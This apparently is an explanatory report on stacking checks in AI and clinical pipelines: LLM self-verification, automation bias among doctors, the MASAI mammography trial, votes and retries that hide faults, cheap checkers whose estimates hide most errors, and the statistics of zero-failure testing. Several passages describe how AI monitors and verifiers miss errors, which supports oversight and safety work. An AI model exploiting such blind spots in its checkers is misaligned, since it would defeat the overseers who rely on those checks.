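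With the same six models, this lowered the average false-accept rate from about 73% to 40%, but it also lowered the share of right answers that passed from about 84% to 62%. If half of the answers were wrong, about 61% of the accepted ones would be right, compared with 54% for the ordinary check. Over five rounds of revision, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41% instead of letting it fall to 39%, but it did not lead to many corrections.

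A smaller experiment suggests that extra evidence helps a checker only if it bears directly on the disputed point. Five models judged claims about whether a marked region lay in, for example, the left or right half of an image. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, in 57% when given the region's horizontal position, and in 44% when given its vertical position instead, which could not settle the question.

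### Several attempts to compare

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reply to the pessimistic results. They had a model make ten attempts at long office tasks, such as writing a report from a folder of files. The same model then checked the attempts, using tools to read the source files and redo calculations. One copy of the model investigated claims that differed between attempts. A second, in a separate context, tried to refute claims that the attempts agreed on. A third reviewed the evidence, chose the best attempt and corrected it.

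In the paper's example, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft and report 100 million, while a third takes 120 million from the final report. All three give the currency as dollars. The first copy finds that the final report replaced the draft. The second copy looks up the currency and finds that it should be euros. Comparing the attempts could not have revealed this second error.

The table shows average scores on five sets of tasks. All the methods below the first row used the same ten attempts:

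| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checking and revising with the same tools, without the VeriHarness procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Access to the files and tools thus accounts for about half of the gain, and the procedure accounts for the rest. Zhang and colleagues give four reasons why a model can find its own errors. Several attempts reveal alternatives, a checker can concentrate on one claim at a time, the files contain evidence that the model overlooked in its attempts, and written instructions record what went wrong in earlier tasks. Instructions that the model wrote from its own past failures raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 and 5.7 points on the two benchmarks tested, compared with no instructions.

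The method is much less effective when all the attempts agree. On one benchmark, 34% of the values that all ten Opus 4.8 attempts shared were wrong. Choosing the best attempt improved the score by 6.1 points on tasks where the attempts differed, but by only 0.6 points where they gave the same answer. The copy that challenged shared claims never rejected a correct one. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. Even when a model has evidence available, it can miss an error because it checks the same places as before.

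### When a weaker but different checker is better

Software engineers faced a similar choice between repeating a good check and adding a different one. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied Eckhardt and Lee's idea of varying difficulty to methods of finding faults in a single program. As with separately written programs, only a combination of different methods can do better than it would if their failures were independent.

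Their data come from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs. Of the computer science students who took part, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. One fault escaped 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers, while another escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers. From such figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that two people would both miss:

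| Program | Two readers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

In both programs, a reader followed by a tester missed fewer faults than two readers, although testers were less accurate on their own. In the second program, a reader missed 44.0% of all faults and a tester missed 49.3%. But the second person only matters for faults that the first has missed. A second reader would miss 57% of those (25.3/44.0), while a tester would miss 41% (17.9/44.0).

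The general rule compares the same two rates. Let p_A and p_B be the overall miss rates of methods A and B, and θ_A and θ_B their miss rates on each fault. After one round of A, switching to B is better than repeating A if

p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)/p_A < p_A + Var(θ_A)/p_A.

The left side is B's miss rate on the faults that A missed, and the right side is A's miss rate on those same faults. If the two methods' difficulties are uncorrelated, the left side equals p_B. The second method may therefore be weaker than the first overall, but only up to a point, and the earlier method B, with its 40% miss rate, was too weak.

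If two rounds of method A miss as many faults as two rounds of method B, one round of each always misses fewer, unless exactly the same faults are hard for both methods. If the two methods miss different numbers, the best combination depends on which kinds of fault are common. The testers missed 29% of the faults that involved the labels for train routes, compared with 70% for the readers. On the other faults, the testers missed 55% and the readers 33%. A quarter of the planted faults involved route labels. If half had, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two testers would miss 19.2% of all faults, and one tester and one reader would miss 19.4%. Even this small advantage for two testers may not be real, because the calculation ignores differences in difficulty within each class of faults, which makes repeating a method look better than it is.

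The number of faults found can also be misleading, because a method that finds many harmless faults may improve a program less than one that finds a few serious ones. Littlewood and colleagues therefore also weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail.

The same comparison applies to a long series of AI checks. In Han's first example, 49 of the 1,000 errors are left after five checks, and a sixth run of the same checker would accept 78% of them, leaving 38. A different checker whose errors are unrelated to those of the first would leave 29, even if it accepted 60% of all wrong answers, twice the first checker's original rate. It would be the better choice as long as it did not reject more right answers.

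## Human reviewers, and checks that conceal failures

In many high-stakes pipelines, a person makes the last check, and their errors may have little in common with a model's. As with any second reviewer, the person's usefulness depends on m, the share of the pipeline's misses that they also miss. Testing the person without showing them the machine's answer can underestimate m, because seeing that answer may change their judgement.

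*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an eye-tracking study that measured this change. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, so m rose from 29% to 61%. If an AI missed 10% of cancers, a reader working without prompts would also miss 29% of those, or 2.9% of all cancers. With prompts, the share missed by both would be 6.1%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in routine screening may differ.

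### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as seems to have happened in the eye-tracking study.

Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

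| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones.

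Training in the use of AI did not prevent the problem in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations:

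| Result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the reasoning score on the other three fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of this gap may come from correct advice helping the other group. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect, as Sánchez points out.

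People may mislead doctors just as easily as AI does. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The medical reference service epocrates summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that having people and models work together improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better.

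A reviewer who can dismiss the machine's alarms may dismiss a correct one and so miss a hazard that the machine caught. This cannot happen if the machine and the reviewer must both approve each case.

### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

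A rise in the reviewer's miss rate can offset part of the benefit of a better pipeline. Suppose 10% of a pipeline's outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses 16% of the errors, as in the laboratory. Out of 1,000 outputs, 16 errors get through. If better models reduce the error rate to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate rises to 30%, three errors get through. The number of errors that get past the reviewer falls only about fivefold, even though the pipeline makes ten times fewer.

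The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

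Researchers have found few remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

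One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows*. One group saw the AI's analysis of each written case before giving their own. The other answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI also listed where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed.

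Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered first and revised after seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, the analysis improved the score for these decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

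These results don't favour judging before seeing the AI's view, but the AI was usually right, so following it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so they did not test how well either order protects against wrong advice. They cite earlier radiology studies in which seeing the AI's view first anchored people's judgement.

The order also affected the AI. When physicians went first, their answers were part of its input, and its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. To get two independent opinions, a designer has to hide each answer from the other party until both have finished. Recording the person's first answer also shows how well they perform without help and how often they disagree with the machine.

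Reviewers may also do better if they know which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI use worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings of the advice by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Models may be better at spotting planted errors than errors another model made itself, since models often share mistakes. The traffic light could then turn green for a wrong answer and make automation bias worse.

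### The MASAI trial

People and AI worked well together in a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the detection and workload results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening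 with standard double*, reading, added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years:

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
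| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The evidence on interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did.

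The last row of the table probably overstates how many harmful misses the AI prevented. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them earlier may help patients, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in-situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

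### Why MASAI's arrangement worked

MASAI tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The arrangement probably succeeded partly because it directed radiologists' attention to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women. Only 7% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10 and were therefore read twice, but they contained 85% of the cancers found at screening. One in 14 of these examinations led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 1,000 among the rest.

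Lång and colleagues deliberately let the AI influence radiologists. They expected that radiologists who knew the risk score would miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. The radiologists saw the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves, which gave them a chance to notice things the AI had not marked.

The radiologists also kept the final decision. The AI flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled only 38.9% of them. They could check a marked area by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis can take as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis.

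The main weakness of such an arrangement is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reading, by someone who expects to find nothing. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI version, in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. The trial also found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI than without it (31 against 40). This difference could be due to chance, but these cancers can be hard to see, and a system that tended to miss them would at first produce a difference like this.

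The radiologists were mostly experienced and worked at one centre with one AI system. Lång and colleagues warned that evidence of safety could later lead to over-reliance. Continued monitoring is therefore important. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Another option is to hide the AI's result from the radiologists during their first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this with two radiologists per examination. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this method did better than conventional double reading. Unlike MASAI's triage, it prevents the AI from influencing the first readings, but it does not reduce the number of those readings.

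### Faults that votes and retries hide

Redundancy lets a system continue to work when one of its parts breaks, which also makes the fault harder to notice. Suppose three models screen prescriptions by majority vote. As in the earlier voting example, each misses 10% of hazards and objects to 5% of harmless cases, independently of the others. Then an update breaks one model, so that it approves everything. For 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of them hazardous, the results would be:

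| Result | All three models work | One approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 2.8 | 19 |
| Harmless prescriptions blocked | 72 | 25 |
| Share of blocked prescriptions that are hazardous | 58% | 77% |

The system now misses almost seven times as many hazards, but it looks better to the staff because they see fewer false alarms and a larger share of the alarms are justified.

Retries can hide a fault in the same way. If a search tool fails on 1% of attempts and the pipeline allows two retries, the tool almost always returns a result. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the tool still returns a result in 99.2% of cases (1 − 0.2³). Someone who monitors only the final results may not notice the fault until the tool gets much worse.

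How long such faults last depends on how often someone looks for them. Suppose a component develops faults at a rate λ, and a test every T finds and repairs them. About λT faults arise between two tests, and each has existed for T/2 on average when the test finds it. The share of time for which the component is broken is therefore about

(λT × T/2)/T = λT/2.

The approximation holds when λT is small. With one fault a year on average, the figures are:

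| Time between tests | Share of time broken (λT/2) | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 50% | 37% |
| Three months | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| One month | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| One day | 0.14% | 0.14% |

If each of the three models develops this kind of fault once a year and staff test all three once a month, the majority's average miss rate is about 5% instead of 2.8%. With daily tests, it is 2.9%.

The timing of the tests also matters. If staff test two components on the same day, both go longest without a test at the same time, so both are broken at once for about (λT)²/3 of the time. Multiplying their separate shares of broken time would give only (λT)²/4. Testing them half a period apart lowers the figure to 5(λT)²/24, a reduction of more than a third for the same number of tests.

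These tests have to check each component alone, on cases with known answers, because a test of the whole system may pass while one part is broken. Between tests, a log of every vote and retry can make many faults easy to see, such as a model that never objects or a tool that suddenly needs 1.24 attempts per search instead of 1.01.

Hospitals have used a faulty component for a long time without noticing. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Hundreds of US hospitals introduced it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge the overall miss rate. They can also recognise sepsis without an alert, which probably helped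 hide the program's misses.

### Agreement mistaken for correctness

A system conceals errors if it treats agreement between its parts as proof that an answer is right. Kohli's nine judges, for example, were wrong on 9% of their unanimous verdicts. A company can make the same mistake if it bases its quality figures on the checker whose errors those figures should reveal.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied this problem in cascades, where a cheap model answers every question and a checker selects which answers to replace with those of a stronger, more expensive model. The researchers used mathematics problems with known solutions but hid the solutions from the checker. This let them compare the true error rate with the checker's estimate, which is all that many companies would have.

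In one experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered school-level problems and GPT-4o mini checked the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the small model on corrections of the answers the checker rejected. They hoped this would reduce its mistakes, but it made the model worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed at about 3%. The experiment used only one training run, so the course of the decline may not be typical, but that can't explain such a large gap.

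The checker was also worse at finding the errors of more capable models. GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of wrong answers from the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. More capable models make fewer errors, though, so the total number that get through does not necessarily rise.

A stronger checker accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the small model's wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. GPT-4.1 sent 46% of all answers to the expensive model, although only 39% were wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it rejected about 37 wrong ones and 9 right ones.

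Monitoring figures can improve while most errors remain. Rajput and colleagues tried to correct a model by training it on the errors a checker caught. They could not get this to work with real language models, so they simulated a simpler system in which it did. The errors the checker caught fell from about 10% to 5.5% of answers, but the errors it missed fell only from 33% to 25%, because the training did not correct answers the checker had accepted. By the checker's estimate, just under 5% of the delivered answers were wrong.

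In the same simulation, using four checkers with separate blind spots lowered the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Real checkers would probably do less well, since their blind spots overlap. Auditing a random 40% of answers and using the results for training lowered the error rate only to 22%, because the checker could already judge most of the audited answers.

Audits are much more useful for finding the problem than for fixing it. If a quarter of delivered answers are wrong, even a small random sample will show that an estimate of 5% is far too low. The sample must include answers that every checker accepted, and the auditor needs a separate source of truth, such as the original patient record. The consistency floor requires no such source, but it reveals only some of the shared errors.

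### Reviewers who rely on one another

Knowing that another check exists may also make people less careful. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. Guards may neglect their duties because they expect others to catch what they miss, managers who feel safer may take greater risks, and each new guard is another insider who could help a thief.

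A simple calculation shows how much carelessness would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who works alone misses a share p of hazards. With a second reviewer, each becomes less careful and misses a larger share, p′. If their errors are independent, the pair misses p′² of hazards, so it does worse than one careful reviewer when

p′ > √p.

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors when working alone may become less careful when paired. If each then misses about 32%, the pair catches no more errors than one reviewer working alone. That limit falls to 22% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Sagan's argument doesn't establish how large the effect is in practice, and such a large loss of care may be unusual. But a smaller loss would still make the second reviewer less valuable than we would expect from testing each reviewer separately.

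Reviewers can more easily rely on one another when they can see each other's verdicts. In the MASAI trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, which is normal practice in that region. The trial therefore compared AI support with this form of double reading rather than with two independent readings, which might have found more cancers.

Relying on a machine may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs when the machine fails. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could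 explain the decline. If the doctors' skills did decline, their results with AI might not show it, so hospitals would have to test them without AI.

Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with or override AI, although nobody has yet shown that this rate predicts safety. A fall in disagreements, say from 5% of cases to 1%, can mean either that the AI has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking it.

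Adding known errors to reviewers' normal work can help tell these apart. If reviewers still catch the planted errors, the AI has probably improved, but if they catch fewer than before, they are probably checking less carefully. The experiment by Evans and colleagues shows that this can be done without making hazards noticeably more common. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, however, and someone has to remove them before they affect a patient. Some planted cases should pair a hazard with a confident machine verdict of "safe", because a reviewer who finds hazards in unmarked cases may still miss them when the machine has approved the case.

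## Estimating the miss rate of a whole pipeline

The easiest way to estimate a pipeline's miss rate is to test each part separately and multiply the results. The product is reliable only if testers measure each stage on cases that the earlier stages handled correctly, and each check on errors that the earlier checks missed. Separate tests rarely use such cases, so the product can be very inaccurate.

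A component's score is also a poor guide to the whole pipeline's performance if other components change its output. In an example from *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, but 88 were valid after a refinement loop. Measuring both the model and the system requires recording each output before another component acts on it.

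### Errors that earlier stages really make

Checkers often do better on planted errors than on real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review circuit designs written in code. For each of 42 designs, it compared an error that a language model had made with one planted by a small automatic change. The reviewers missed the real error in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A planted error may be easier to spot because it changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own error is in code that looks right as a whole.

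*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) found a larger gap between planted and real errors in a system that answers questions from a database and withholds doubtful answers. The system withheld 70–100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had actually produced. Even the planted-error results overstated how well the system detected errors, because it had already withheld 33–42% of the same answers before the researchers altered them. A tester should therefore run each case with and without the planted error and measure how often the error changes the system's decision.

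A better test of a checker uses errors collected from the earlier stages in normal operation. If L is the share of hazards that the stages lose, the share that also gets past checkers A and B is

L × (A's miss rate on those hazards) × (B's miss rate on the hazards that A also missed).

This is exact even if the checkers' errors are strongly correlated, but measuring the last rate, B's miss rate on hazards that A missed, takes many cases. Suppose 1,000 hazards enter the pipeline, the stages lose 78, and A misses 16 of these. Only those 16 can be used to measure how much B adds. Even if B catches all of them, its true miss rate on such cases could plausibly be as high as 17%.

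*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared an estimate from separate tests with the results of a whole vote. Three models each read a chemical's hazard codes from images of an official web page, and a program took the majority verdict on each code. The models' separate results gave an estimated failure rate of 3.6–6.2% for the vote, while the same method applied to the vote's own results gave 1.2–5.0%. The first estimate assumed that the models failed independently, which predicted about three runs in which both weaker models failed, but there were none. The test covered only nine chemicals, so this may be chance. The best single model never failed, so the vote could not improve on it.

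The researchers gave the models saved copies of the correct pages, which left out any errors by the agents that normally find and capture them. A wrong page would mislead all three models at once. The program that combines the verdicts can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the models' errors would spoil the vote with probability J, the total is

v + (1 − v)J,

which is never below v, however many models vote. The vote's only failure in the experiment came from this part of the system. A technical fault had removed one model's answer, and the two remaining models had to agree.

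### The rule of three

A test without a single miss does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent hazardous cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a pipeline misses none of 300 hazardous cases, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 hazardous cases with no misses. If one prescription in 100 is dangerous, a random sample would need about 300,000 prescriptions to include 3,000 dangerous ones, and someone would have to identify them.

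Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this rule of three in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or as high as 12 in 100.

The same caution applies to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Passing all 520 is also only weak evidence that a change has halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely at the old rate as at the new one.

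A good system can fail a test that allows no misses. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, it would have only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 hazardous cases without a miss. The tester can allow for a few misses by planning a larger test. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300 cases. The tester has to fix the size of the test in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

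Repeated runs of one case do not count as separate cases. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, the best model made no mistakes in ten runs on each of nine chemicals. Treating these as nine cases gives an upper limit of 28% on its error rate. The limit would be about 3% if all 90 runs were independent.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper limits for separate parts makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level. Suppose four stages each handle 3,000 hazardous cases without a miss. Each stage then has an upper limit of 0.1%, and adding the four gives 0.4% for the chain. But if the product rule holds, the chance of no misses in any stage is (1 − P)³⁰⁰⁰, where P is the chain's miss rate, so the limit for the whole chain is also 0.1%. An end-to-end test with no misses gives the same limit from 3,000 cases instead of 12,000 separate stage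 tests, and does not depend on the product rule.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

Much stricter targets are impractical to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

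Developers can extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate as they remove faults, but reaching the target may still take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated for one program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to 0.08% of inputs. The trend predicted that the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

How much redundancy helps depends on how often the redundant parts fail together. Suppose three versions of a program run once a second and decide by majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in any hour. If we don't assume independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

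Testing cannot justify assuming independence at this level of reliability. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so joint failures of any two versions must be at least as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version has a one in 100,000 chance of failing per hour, so two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure, yet the system would be hundreds of times less reliable than calculated.

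Independence would also greatly reduce the number of ordinary tests needed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. Testers start the agent from a prepared position at each step, and the researchers calculate what follows for the whole task if every run fails. If an error had to get past two checkers, the method would need only 47 clean tests of each checker to show a joint miss rate below 0.1%, compared with 3,000 tests of the pair. It would be valid only if each checker missed errors in the tests at least as often as it would miss every error that reaches it in use, including errors the other checker has already missed.

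Retries weaken such evidence further. In the researchers' example, an agent fails all ten runs at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, this evidence gives 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts at single steps is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same evidence supports that 1% limit for only ten attempts. A pipeline has a similar weakness if someone can resubmit a rejected case and keep its earlier approvals.

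Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system had one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the billion-to-one target would take about 16 days. A prescription pipeline can also run test cases much faster than real ones arrive, but someone has to know the right answer to each test case. At five minutes of a pharmacist's time per case, preparing 3,000 cases would take 250 hours. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a billion would take three billion cases and 250 million hours.

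Proof can replace some of the testing. If developers can prove that a program is correct on all but a share w of its inputs, they need to sample only from that share. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this to reduce the three billion runs to about three million when w is 0.1%. This could help with the parts of an LLM pipeline that are ordinary code, such as a rule that blocks any prescription with an empty dose field, but it would not help with a model's reading of a scanned letter.

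Another approach is to measure a failure where it is common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it. The method changes the model so that it fails more often, measures the new rate and uses it to estimate the original model's rate. This may help compare versions of a model, but it relies on the kind of extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned about.

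### End-to-end tests with seeded hazards

A hospital can get enough hazardous cases by creating them. In an end-to-end test with seeded hazards, testers put known hazards into the material that enters the first stage and count how many get past the last check. To test the whole pipeline, they must put the mention of warfarin in a scanned letter, because adding it directly to the list of medicines would bypass the record reader.

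US hospitals have used a test of this kind since 2009. The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals, supplies 10 to 14 fictitious patients and a set of drug orders, many of them unsafe. Staff enter the patients into the hospital's working record system, and licensed prescribers place the orders and record any warnings that appear. According to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, the orders come from real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died.

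Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, used this test to compare a commercial drug database on its own with the same database in hospitals' systems. These are the shares of unsafe orders that produced a correct warning:

| Kind of unsafe order | Database alone | Average of hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
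| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route, such as injection into the wrong place | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders of any kind | 100% | 81.2% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |

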